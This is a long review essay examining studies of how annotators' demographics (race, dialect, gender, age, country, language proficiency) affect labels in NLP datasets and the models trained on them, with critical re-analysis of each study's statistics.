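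The significance tests were t-tests that did not account for repeated ratings by the same worker, but this probably does not overturn the main result. With answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1, the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both treatment conditions. If workers' baselines varied as much as those of the POPQUORN annotators, and all workers rated a similar number of items, the standard error of each difference would be roughly 0.03, and a drop of 0.11 would still be significant. The evidence would be weaker if a few workers did most of the labelling, as often happens on Mechanical Turk.

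### Dialect bias in current language models

The classifiers of 2019 were far simpler than the large language models (LLMs) that researchers and companies now use to label text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 LLMs between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these, but the test is much closer to current practice than tests of the 2019 classifiers.

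The test used 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in standard American English and in AAE. Törnberg produced the AAE versions by applying documented features of AAE grammar, such as multiple negation, "ain't", and leaving out forms of "to be", without changing the content. Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labelled them angry more often, by 15.3 points on average, although the difference was statistically significant in only nine.

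Other judgements showed much larger gaps. On 15 pairs of self-introductions, models were 77 points less likely to call the tone professional when the text was in AAE. By contrast, Törnberg found that giving a person in a standard English text a typically Black name raised "aggressive" labels by only 1.2 points, a difference that was significant in one model. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained models to ignore names, which are easy to audit, without doing the same for dialect, but the experiment did not test this.

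Törnberg asked each model for labels many times, but the main test compared averages for each pair of texts, so the repeated answers did not inflate the sample. The small number of pairs is a weakness. All the models saw the same 20 messages, and one clumsy AAE version could shift all their labels in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 19 separate studies would be. The models also received texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than when a system reviews posts one at a time.

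Bias against a dialect differs from bias in handling statements about a group, and a test of one can be misleading about the other. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four LLMs from Chinese companies on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 errors on the statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When they used only sentences that were identical except for the group named, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, or about three or four sentences out of 96. HateCheck's sentences are all in its own standard wording, so this smaller gap isn't evidence that the model treats AAE fairly.

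Dialect therefore still affects the labels LLMs produce, at least on constructed pairs of texts. Neither study measured how often working moderation systems wrongly remove real AAE posts. The studies also can't show whether annotators' race caused the gap, because LLMs learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text as well as from human ratings.

### African American, LGBTQ and control raters

Testing the effect of annotators' race directly requires people of different races to label the same texts. Goyal and colleagues had their African American, LGBTQ and control pools label the same 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, giving 382,500 ratings. All raters were aged 18 to 35.

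The table shows the odds that the control pool would apply each label, divided by the odds for the other pool. A number below 1 means the control pool applied the label less often.

| Label | Control compared with African American pool | Control compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
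| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Most of these differences are tiny. An odds ratio of 0.942 means that if African American raters called 10% of comments identity attacks, control raters would call 9.5% of them that. The difference for threats is larger in relative terms, but the two pools' average threat ratings differed widely on only 0.5% of comments. The African American and control pools did not differ significantly on overall toxicity, the label that most classifiers learn.

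Even the significant differences are doubtful, because the regression probably did not allow properly for repeated ratings by the same person. Goyal and colleagues entered each rater's ID as a covariate, but the test of their whole model has only three degrees of freedom, far too few for a separate baseline for each rater, and they do not describe a random intercept. They used hundreds of raters, so the average rater must have given at least 380 ratings. With that many ratings per person, an intraclass correlation of 0.05, about a fifth of the value for POPQUORN, would make the true standard errors at least 4.5 times as large as those reported. Of the African American pool's differences from the control pool, only the one for threats would then remain significant.

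Groups with similar average ratings can still disagree about particular comments. On 12.4% of comments, the African American and control pools' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on the four-point scale, with differences in both directions. In one of the researchers' examples, a comment complained that a white man who shot two police officers would be called mentally ill and not a terrorist. All five control raters called it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another comment pointedly noted that news coverage had left out that a killer was black and the victims were white. All of the African American raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did.

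However, the researchers picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and some large differences would arise by chance. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two groups of five people from the same population would differ by at least a point on about 11% of comments. That standard deviation is an assumption and is probably too high for plainly harmless comments. A better check would be to split the control pool at random and count the large differences between its halves.

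Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with 49.5% of comments on which the two pools' averages were equal, and on this basis they recommend specialised pools for such comments. But they had chosen the comments so that about two thirds would mention an identity group, so 71% is not much higher than the share in the whole dataset. The clearer pattern is that equal averages were more common on comments that mentioned neither group. The examples do suggest that race affects how people read sarcasm and insinuation about race, which would be a much narrower effect than a general difference in sensitivity to toxicity.

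### Models trained on each pool's labels

Goyal and colleagues trained three copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, one on each pool's labels. They compared the copies by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test set | Control labels | African American labels | LGBTQ labels | Perspective API |
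|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| Civil Comments (news comments) | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.974 |

The choice of rater pool affected the models, but no pool produced the best model on every test. On news comments, training on African American raters' labels gave a slightly better result than training on control labels, but on HateCheck it gave a worse one. Training on LGBTQ raters' labels gave the best result of the three on HateCheck and the synthetic sentences, and the worst on news comments. The researchers report one score for each model and test. Training the same model twice on the same labels can give slightly different scores, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

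The paper concludes that a small dataset from a specialised pool can produce a better model than a larger dataset from ordinary raters. On HateCheck, the models trained on labels from the LGBTQ, African American and control pools all beat Perspective, which had far more training data. Raters' identity cannot explain the whole advantage, because the control model beat Perspective by more than the African American model did. The gap of 0.046 between the LGBTQ and control models is better evidence for an identity effect.

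Some results for particular words fit the idea that raters know more about their own group. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was better than the control model at distinguishing harmless comments containing "queer" or "homosexual" from toxic comments that did not mention the group. The model trained on African American raters' labels was worse than the control at this for "gay" and "queer". Both models were better than the control for "muslim", although neither pool of raters was chosen for its knowledge of Muslims.

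AUC also depends on who labelled the test set. Other people had already labelled the news comments, so a model that reproduced African American raters' views would score lower wherever those raters disagreed with the existing labels. None of the three test sets was built to measure errors on AAE, so the experiment does not show whether Black annotators' labels would reduce the dialect bias that Sap and colleagues found. Goyal and colleagues suggested running their models on the data from that earlier study, which would connect the two lines of research.

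### Differences that depend on the topic

According to Goyal and colleagues, Larimore and colleagues (2021) also found that White and non-White annotators rated tweets differently, especially those about police brutality, antiracist politics or empowering history. Averaging over all topics would have understated the differences on these three. The dataset was fairly small. The comparison also grouped Black annotators with all other non-White annotators, so it can't show how Black annotators in particular judged the tweets.

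A Harvard study of tweets about race, reported in PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?*, suggests that racial categories may not predict shared views even of which tweets are racist. Martinez, the researcher, found that participants largely agreed that tweets in more aggressive language were more racist. Individual characteristics explained part of the remaining disagreement. The two studies are compatible, because members of each group can disagree widely even when the groups' averages differ on a few topics.

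### Chatbot conversations in DICES

The DICES dataset has many more ratings of each item than most datasets, which makes it useful for studying individual texts. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable and then asked raters whether its last reply was safe. For the part with 350 conversations, they recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial groups. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems in every conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall rating of it "unsafe".

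The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. The published counts show similar losses among Black (6 of 29), White (5 of 30), Asian (5 of 26) and multiracial raters (3 of 16), which makes it less likely that the filter distorted comparisons between these groups. None of the 22 Latino raters were removed.

Everyone rated the same conversations, but there were few raters. If their baselines varied as much as in POPQUORN, the difference between the 23 Black and 25 White raters in how often they answered "unsafe" would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. About a third of all ratings were "unsafe", so a ten-point gap would be important, but a study of this size could easily miss it.

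In their multilevel model, Homan and colleagues found clear effects for some combinations of race and gender but not for race alone. This can happen when women are stricter than men in one racial group and more lenient than men in another, because the differences cancel out in the averages for race and for gender. A model can capture these differences with an interaction term, which lets the effect of gender vary between racial groups.

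Estimating interactions between rater characteristics requires many raters. With five racial groups and two genders, the 104 remaining raters come to about ten per combination. Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES, but their estimates for rare combinations still provide almost no information. For people recorded as "other" on two characteristics, the interval for the effect runs from −3.27 to 3.33. The model gives a 50% probability that the effect has the estimated direction and a 39% probability that it is large. The 39% figure is high only because the interval is so wide, so it is not evidence of a large effect.

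Aroyo and colleagues compared how much the members of each group agreed with one another, and the result depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, a type of statistic that usually corrects for chance. White raters agreed most when the measure was the share of raters who chose their group's most popular answer. A group that answers "safe" most of the time will score high on this second measure even if its members rarely agree about which conversations are unsafe. Correcting for chance removes that advantage.

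### Agreement within and between groups

High agreement within a group does not mean that the group has its own point of view, because Latino raters, for example, might agree with one another and with everyone else. GRASP, a framework that Prabhakaran and others developed, therefore compares agreement within a group with agreement between groups.

Here is a simplified version with invented ratings. Three Black and three White raters judge three chatbot replies.

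| Reply | Black raters | White raters | Agreeing pairs, Black | Agreeing pairs, White | Agreeing pairs, one rater from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about race | Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | Safe, safe, safe | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Direct insult | Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Medical advice | Safe, safe, unsafe | Safe, safe, unsafe | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
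| Total | | | 7 of 9 (78%) | 7 of 9 (78%) | 14 of 27 (52%) |

Dividing agreement within the Black group by agreement between the groups gives 0.78 / 0.52 = 1.5. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the group shares a view that outsiders do not, while one near 1 suggests that knowing a rater's group does little to predict their ratings. A fuller calculation would correct both figures for chance, since people who nearly always answer "safe" will agree whatever they think of a particular reply.

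To see whether the ratio of 1.5 could be a coincidence, a researcher can shuffle the group labels among the six people many times and recalculate the ratio. Each person's ratings have to stay together, because shuffling individual ratings would ignore that some raters are stricter than others. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the most extreme split would occur by chance one time in ten.

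The ratio also needs a breakdown by item. In the example, the two groups gave identical ratings to the insult and the medical advice, and all the difference comes from the joke about race. Without the joke, the ratio falls to 0.86, which is below 1 because so few people rated each reply. A practitioner who saw only the overall figure of 1.5 might recruit a balanced pool for every kind of reply, when in this case only the jokes about race would need one.

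## Gender, age and education

Researchers have compared men's and women's labels more often than those of most other groups, partly because few datasets have enough annotators in any other pair of groups. Some studies report significant differences and others report none. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the differences are often only about 1% of the rating scale, and whether they are significant depends largely on how researchers count the sample.

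### Four benchmarks with few gender differences

*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared male and female annotators on four datasets. The p-values in the table are already corrected for multiple tests.

| Task | Items | Men | Women | p-value for a gender difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate headlines for six emotions and for how positive they are | 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
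| Rate how similar and how related two words are | 498 | 196 | 157 | 0.053 (similar), 0.79 (related) |
| Rate the sentiment of tweets and blog posts | 14,071 | 736 | 744 | 0.021 |
| Judge whether a writer believes a statement (natural language inference) | 1,200 | 282 | 211 | 0.76 |

A permutation test shuffled the gender labels among the annotators up to 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a larger difference between the groups than the real labels did. The test kept each annotator's ratings together, which avoids the main weakness of the first POPQUORN analysis.

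Only the sentiment ratings differed significantly. Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or one of the extremes. A comparison of averages could miss this difference. However, Biester and colleagues decided which answers to compare after looking at bar charts of the data, which makes a chance pattern more likely to appear statistically significant.

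A second analysis tested whether annotators agreed more with the combined label of their own gender than with that of the other gender, and whether the overall label matched one gender better. None of the 33 comparisons was significant after correction. Annotators tended to agree most with the label that combined everyone's annotations, which suggests that the number of people behind a label mattered more than their gender.

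The four negative results vary in how informative they are. The word-pair result is fairly strong evidence against a large difference, because the dataset's makers deliberately included pairs that men and women associate differently. The headline result is very weak evidence, because it comes from only six people.

Biester and colleagues warn against extending their result to other tasks or to characteristics such as race. They chose these datasets mainly because the annotators' genders were available. They had written to the researchers behind 23 other papers, and most of the 16 who replied had not collected demographics. They also suggest gender could matter more in labelling hate speech, where annotators may belong to the group under attack.

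### Toxicity labels on Wikipedia comments

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) studied comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten crowdworkers had rated each comment on a five-step scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did (chance-corrected agreement was 0.468 for women and 0.494 for men). Women's average score was 0.043 points lower, and Binns and colleagues concluded that women found the comments less toxic.

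Excell and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, found almost the same gap in the same collection, 0.048 points, but concluded that women found the comments more toxic. Their reading is probably correct, because the scale runs from −2 for "very toxic" to 2 for "very healthy", so a lower score means a more toxic comment. Women also labelled 1.72% more comments as toxic. Whichever reading is right, the gap is only about 1% of the scale's range.

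Both teams then trained separate classifiers on men's and women's labels. Binns and colleagues used a simple model based on words and word pairs, and Excell and Al Moubayed used BERT. The table shows sensitivity, the share of toxic comments that a classifier caught. The teams prepared their data differently, so the figures are not comparable across the two studies.

| Training labels | Binns: men's test labels | Binns: women's test labels | Excell: men's test labels | Excell: women's test labels |
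|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.837 | 0.768 |
| Women's | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.853 | 0.799 |

In both studies, the choice of test labels mattered more than the choice of training labels. Even classifiers trained on women's labels matched men's labels better than women's. Excell and Al Moubayed suggest that women's lower agreement with one another makes their labels harder to predict. In the earlier study, the sampling method may also have contributed. Binns and colleagues drew ten ratings from each gender for every comment, but typically only about three women had rated it, so they drew the same women's ratings repeatedly. An average based on three people is noisier than one based on five or six, and any classifier will match it less well.

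Excell and Al Moubayed report that models trained on women's labels performed 1.8% better, but this figure measures only sensitivity, the share of toxic comments a model catches. A model can catch more toxic comments by flagging more comments of every kind, and the paper does not report how many harmless comments each model flagged.

Excell and Al Moubayed also trained BERT to predict an annotator's gender from a comment the annotator had labelled toxic. Half of the annotators were men, but the model predicted "man" 67.7% of the time, especially when a comment contained many offensive words. Excell and Al Moubayed treat this as evidence that men and women label differently. But a model that can't distinguish men from women could also predict "man" two thirds of the time. In the actual data, the number of offensive words per comment had nearly the same distribution in the comments men labelled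 toxic as in those women labelled toxic.

### A 4.9-point change in measured accuracy

Ding, You and colleagues (2022) report a much larger figure in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*. They took 500 short clips of people talking on YouTube from MOSEI, an existing sentiment dataset. They recruited 1,034 Americans to rate the speakers' attitudes from −3 to 3, and kept the ratings of 886. Each clip came in four versions (the full clip, the transcript, the silent video and the audio), and each annotator rated 30 random samples drawn from all four.

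Group differences in the ratings were small. In a multilevel model, ratings rose by an estimated 0.0045 points per year of the annotator's age, or about 0.14 points over 30 years. Women differed from other annotators by 0.066 points (standard error 0.032), about 1% of the scale's range.

Ding and colleagues then asked how much the make-up of the annotator pool could change a model's measured accuracy. They took three models trained on MOSEI's original labels and divided their new annotators into 16 groups by age and gender. They weighted the groups to produce one set of test labels as close as possible to the originals and another as far from them as possible. A third set used weights that matched the US population.

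| Test labels | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet | MOSEI's original human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the originals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| US population | 77.0% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 80.6% |
| Furthest from the originals | 72.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

MulT's accuracy was 4.9 points lower against the furthest labels than against the closest, because the labels used to score its predictions changed while the predictions stayed the same. The original human labels, also unchanged, lost 3.3 points in the same comparison. Ding and colleagues never trained a model on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show that different annotators would produce a different model.

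Changing the labels used to score a model can still matter for fairness. If older users judge a system by different standards from younger users, it may make more mistakes by the older users' standards, even if its developers never change it. But 4.9 points is close to a worst case, since the researchers searched for the weights that would produce the largest gap. With about 15 ratings per clip and 16 groups, the average group supplied less than one rating per clip, so the most distant labels probably reflect a lot of noise as well as differences of opinion. Weighting the annotators to match the US population lowered the models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

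### Who labels a tweet as sexist?

Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant effect of gender or age in their multilevel analysis of tweets from EXIST 2024, a sexism detection competition, even though texts about gender should be a good place to find a gender difference. Women's odds of calling a tweet sexist were 1.06 times men's. When the researchers took a majority vote within each gender, the two votes matched on 74% of tweets.

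Individual annotators differed far more. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the English annotators called between 10.5% and 93.0% of their assigned tweets sexist. Part of this range is due to differences in the tweets, since each panel of six people labelled a different set of about 57.

Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 92% of the variation in labels to the tweets and conclude that demographics account for only 8%. Their published variances do not support this division. The 92.3% appears to come from this calculation:

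(33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30) / (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 0.923

The first three numbers are the variances between tweets, between individual annotators and between the two languages. The last, 3.29, is the residual variance assumed for every dataset in this type of regression. Differences between tweets make up about 79% of the total and differences between annotators about 13%, while the remaining 8% is the assumed residual. The calculation excludes the contribution of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region because the model includes them as fixed effects.

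A group difference can be large even if it explains only a tiny share of the variance. Suppose 5% of annotators belong to a group whose odds of calling a tweet sexist are 2.7 times everyone else's. This would add only about 0.05 to the total variance of 42.85, or roughly 0.1%, because the group is so small. The share also depends on which tweets the dataset's makers choose. Adding plainly harmless and plainly sexist tweets would increase the variation between tweets and lower the share without changing anyone's opinion.

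The largest odds ratios in the study should also be checked against its list of participants. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of calling a tweet sexist, and that annotators in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of annotators in Europe. They link the first result to Black women's experience of discrimination. But the list includes only about 35 Black annotators, all of whom lived in Africa and labelled English tweets. Only five White annotators lived in Africa, all aged 46 or over.

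The regression can separate the effect of being Black from that of living in Africa only by comparing those 35 people with those five White annotators. If the five were unusually reluctant to call tweets sexist, the estimate for Africa would be very low and the estimate for Black annotators high to compensate. Multiplying the two odds ratios gives roughly 0.3, so the Black annotators in this study were less likely than comparable White Europeans to call a tweet sexist. The paper's table does not mark the coefficient for Black annotators as significant at the 5% level.

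The results for Latino annotators (odds ratio 0.46) and for people with only a high school education (0.63) are based on many more people, including over 150 Latino annotators of Spanish tweets. It is unclear why education would matter. The result could reflect attitudes, familiarity with academic definitions of sexism, or something else that varies with schooling.

Other work on sexism detection gives demographics a larger role. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Tahaei and Bergler's 2024 analysis emphasised annotators' country of origin and linguistic background. Tahaei and Bergler (2025) later gave a classifier the demographics of each EXIST annotator and found that it outperformed standard models, especially on tweets the annotators disagreed about. This is compatible with the absence of a gender effect, because a classifier can use other characteristics or combinations of characteristics.

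### Tasks where a difference seems more likely

These studies suggest some patterns but are too few and too different from one another to establish a rule. Gender differences have appeared more often when annotators rate tone on a graded scale than when they judge what a text implies. A scale can show that one group avoids extreme ratings, as in the sentiment data, but a yes-or-no question may not. Given the EXIST result, a topic's connection to the annotators' identity seems to be a less reliable predictor of group differences than one might expect.

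Age has been a somewhat better predictor of judgements of tone and harm. It affected the ratings of the YouTube clips and of the chatbot conversations that Homan and colleagues analysed. The effect may also depend on where people live. Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of D3CODE, an international dataset of offensiveness ratings, into two halves and found that neither age nor gender had a clear effect by itself in both halves. Age did have a clear effect among Egyptian annotators.

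Annotators' education has been linked to differences in how they judge politeness, answer questions and identify sexism. In question answering, these differences may partly reflect reading skill, which would make them differences in accuracy more than in viewpoint.

Some practitioners already recruit on the assumption that gender matters. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic dialects, used three annotators per dialect and required at least one to be a woman. This guarantees that a woman sees every comment, but three people are too few to show whether gender contributes to differences in their labels. In one dialect group, the share of comments that an annotator labeled sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%.

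## First language and country

An annotator's country or first language, as recorded in a dataset's documentation, may indicate how well they read English, which varieties of English they know, or what they know and believe about a country's politics and customs. For example, a Nigerian lawyer might read English perfectly and follow American elections closely but miss an Australian slur.

When annotators disagree, a practitioner should correct a label if the annotator misread the sentence. A label from an annotator who understood the sentence but judged it by different norms is a legitimate reading, and changing it would remove information.

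### Proficiency in the language

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) provide the clearest evidence on what people can label without knowing a language, using a task with right answers. In *Quality at a Glance*, they audited 205 samples from five large collections of web text that developers use to train translation systems and language models. For each sample, a volunteer read about 100 lines and marked each as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences, and in 87, less than half the text was usable. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in one collection was actually Twi, spoken mostly in Ghana.

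Some of the 51 volunteers had to label languages they did not speak, using dictionaries and web searches. To check their work, Kreutzer and colleagues had proficient and non-proficient speakers label the same pairs of English and foreign sentences in ten languages.

| Labels to choose from | Average match with the proficient speaker | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or faulty | 79% | 64–96% |
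| Four categories | 65% | 55–77% |
| Six categories | 54% | 41–73% |

(The paper prints higher averages for four and six categories, 72% and 66%, but these do not match its figures for the ten languages.)

Kreutzer and colleagues take the 79% as strong evidence that good annotation does not require proficiency. The figure is less impressive given that only 29% of pairs were correct in the average language of the collection these pairs came from, so a volunteer who marked everything as faulty would have been right about 71% of the time. The ten languages may have had a different share of correct pairs. The volunteers did much better on text in a single language, where they matched proficient speakers 98% of the time even with six categories.

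The audit shows that people can find serious faults in text without being fluent in its language. One "translation" paired an English sentence about Boris Johnson with a Dutch one about Mark Rutte, a mismatch that readers can notice without knowing Dutch. It is much harder to judge from a dictionary whether a sentence sounds natural. The audit could not measure this, because it had no category for text that was in the right language but unnatural. It also had no clear rule for sentences in a neighbouring dialect.

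Faulty text probably affects the models trained on it. Across 21 languages, the share of correct sentences had a correlation of 0.44 with the translation quality of a system trained partly on these collections. The amount of data had a stronger correlation with translation quality, at 0.66.

Disagreements about offensive language are harder to classify. Psychologists have found that insults feel weaker in a second language, so a person who understands every word may still rate them as less offensive. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) used a hate speech task in English and German to test whether a change of language also makes people less consistent over time. They did not find the expected drop in consistency, but annotators overall repeated their own earlier labels less reliably than dataset makers tend to assume.

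In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners should routinely measure annotators' consistency by having them label some items twice. This can catch guessing, but not an annotator who misreads an idiom the same way both times or consistently finds English insults mild.

Asking annotators whether they understood a text is not a reliable check either. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries, all of whom had reported a high level of English, rated English comments and could choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this option for about 6% of comments, compared with 2–4% in the other five regions. It seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood English comments less well than everyone else. They may just have been more willing to admit confusion.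 Women also chose the option more often than men (5% versus 3%), which fits a difference in confidence better than a difference in reading ability.

### Familiarity with a variety of English

Fluent speakers can miss an idiom or tone from another country. Annotators labelled a tweet less harshly when Sap and colleagues told them it was in AAE, possibly because some had misjudged an unfamiliar dialect. Irony is a useful test of familiarity because a reader who takes an ironic remark literally has misunderstood it.

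*EPIC* (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, 600 each from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seventy-four native English speakers, about 15 from each country, judged whether the replies were ironic. Each annotator labelled texts from all five countries. The recruitment website had no available annotators living in India, so the Indian annotators lived elsewhere and may have known other varieties of English better than most people in India do.

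Irish annotators matched the majority label best, with an average kappa of 0.50, and Indian annotators matched it worst, with 0.41 (p = 0.062). The gap between White and Asian annotators was similar (0.49 and 0.41, p = 0.026), but most of the 18 Asian annotators were probably Indian, so these may be nearly the same comparison. Neither result would be significant after correcting for even two tests.

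Frenda and colleagues then trained a separate BERT model on each nationality's labels and ran all five on the same test texts. Any two of these models gave the same answer for 88% to 97% of the texts. Models trained on men's and women's labels agreed on 85%, and models trained on different generations' labels agreed on 71% to 87%. The paper concludes that different annotators produce very different models, but nationality produced smaller differences than gender or generation.

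Even this similarity may not reflect agreement about irony, because the models may rarely have labeled a text ironic. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of ironic texts a model identifies with the share of its "ironic" predictions that are correct. If these are averages of the F1 scores for ironic and non-ironic texts, a model that labeled every text "not ironic" would score about 0.43. The Australian and Indian models scored 0.435 and 0.432 on test labels from annotators of their own nationality. The models also had little to learn from, because each text had fewer than one label per country on average.

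*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the project to 18,778 exchanges in nine languages and 25 varieties, annotated by 506 native speakers. The researchers measured polarization with an index that is high when annotators of each nationality agree with one another but the annotators as a whole disagree. Like Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, they compared the results with those for random groups of the same size.

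| Language | Countries compared | Polarization by nationality | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Spanish | 5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| German | 3 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Portuguese | 2 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| French | 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Nationality therefore explains very little of the disagreement in English, Spanish and German. It may explain more in Portuguese and French, but the paper gives these averages without margins of error.

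If familiarity with a variety mattered, each nationality should stand apart most clearly on texts from its own country. Casola and colleagues calculated the index for each nationality and variety, counting only texts that most annotators of that nationality called ironic. Indian annotators fit the prediction, with 0.50 on Indian texts and 0.35 to 0.39 on the others. Casola and colleagues see a similar connection in several other varieties, but the full results are less convincing. Australian annotators had their lowest score on Australian texts. Across the five languages, 6 of the 17 nationalities scored highest on their own variety, and chance would produce about five.

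Casola and colleagues told PolyLM, a 2023 language model, to answer as a person of a given nationality, rather than training models on each nationality's labels. For English, this changed PolyLM's F1 score on that nationality's labels by less than 0.02 in either direction. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in the competition that *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes. Some of its texts have only two annotators, too few to represent five nationalities.

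Neither dataset records what the people who wrote the replies meant. If practitioners asked them, they could treat a label that missed intended irony as an error, because the writer's intention determines whether a reply is ironic. There is no comparable way to settle whether an ironic reply is also offensive.

### Knowledge of a country's culture and politics

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared hate speech labels from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 posts, 980 from an older, mostly American collection and 600 from online discussions in the other four countries. The 1,061 annotators were citizens and residents of their countries and had spent most of their lives there. Five people from each country labelled every post, and a majority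 vote decided that country's label.

The five countries' labels were not all the same for 692 posts (43.8%). To see how much of this was ordinary disagreement between annotators, Lee and colleagues compared the countries with panels of five annotators picked at random from the 25 who labelled each post.

| Panels compared | Posts with the same label |
|---|---|
| Australia and the United Kingdom | 83.7% |
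| Two random panels | About 81% |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

On average, panels from different countries disagreed only about two percentage points more often than random panels. If random panels split in the same proportions as the countries did, five of them would fail to agree on roughly 39% of posts, so most of the 43.8% disagreement would remain even if country made no difference. Some pairs of countries differ much more than the average, and the gap between Singapore and South Africa is far larger than chance would produce.

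Culture may not fully explain that gap. Lee and colleagues had to recruit Singaporeans on a different platform, and the Singaporean annotators agreed with one another least (0.344 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with 0.462 for Americans), which would lower their agreement with every other country. But the Americans also came from a separate platform, and their labels matched the British ones better than random panels matched each other, so changing platforms does not always lower agreement.

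Lee and colleagues also found that annotators from two countries agreed less when the cultural distance between the countries was greater, with a correlation of −0.66. This correlation is based on ten pairs of only five countries, so one unusual country, such as Singapore, affects four of the ten pairs.

Some disagreements seem to come from missing knowledge. One post is a joke about trees in Harlem, which reads as an insult only if you know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood in New York. The South African panel voted that it was not hateful, and the other four panels voted that it was. Annotators who did not know what Harlem was got the label wrong, even if their reasoning was sensible. The panels also agreed less often on the 600 posts from the four countries outside the United States (76.2%) than on the mostly American posts (80.5%), as one would expect if local references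 caused some of the disagreement.

Other disagreements are legitimate, because people can understand a post about a political party and still disagree about whether it is hateful. Two of the researchers classified the likely causes of disagreement for 400 posts. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, 37.5% to subjective matters such as personal bias or attitudes to swearing, and the rest to missing information and careless labelling. These are guesses, since the researchers did not ask annotators to explain their labels. The two researchers also agreed only moderately before discussing the posts (kappa 0.556).

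The annotators' country also changed how accurate a model appeared. A November 2023 version of GPT-4, since replaced by newer models, matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. The gap remained on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed (95% and 87%), so noisy labels cannot fully explain it.

D3CODE covers many more countries. Each participant rated the offensiveness of 40 English comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. Davani and colleagues recruited at least 100 people in every country except South Korea and Qatar. With samples that large, a country's average would have a margin of error of only about 0.1 standard deviations, even if individual baselines varied as much as in POPQUORN. The paper reports that annotators in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different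 labels, but it presents most of its results by region.

The regional differences are modest. Davani and colleagues divided agreement within each region by agreement with outsiders, the same kind of ratio as in GRASP. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest ratio, 1.36, followed by North America with 1.31. The ratio for the Sinosphere, the region that includes China, was 1.00. The underlying levels of agreement were very low. North Americans' agreement was 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with everyone else, so knowing that an annotator is North American would help very little in predicting their rating of a particular comment.

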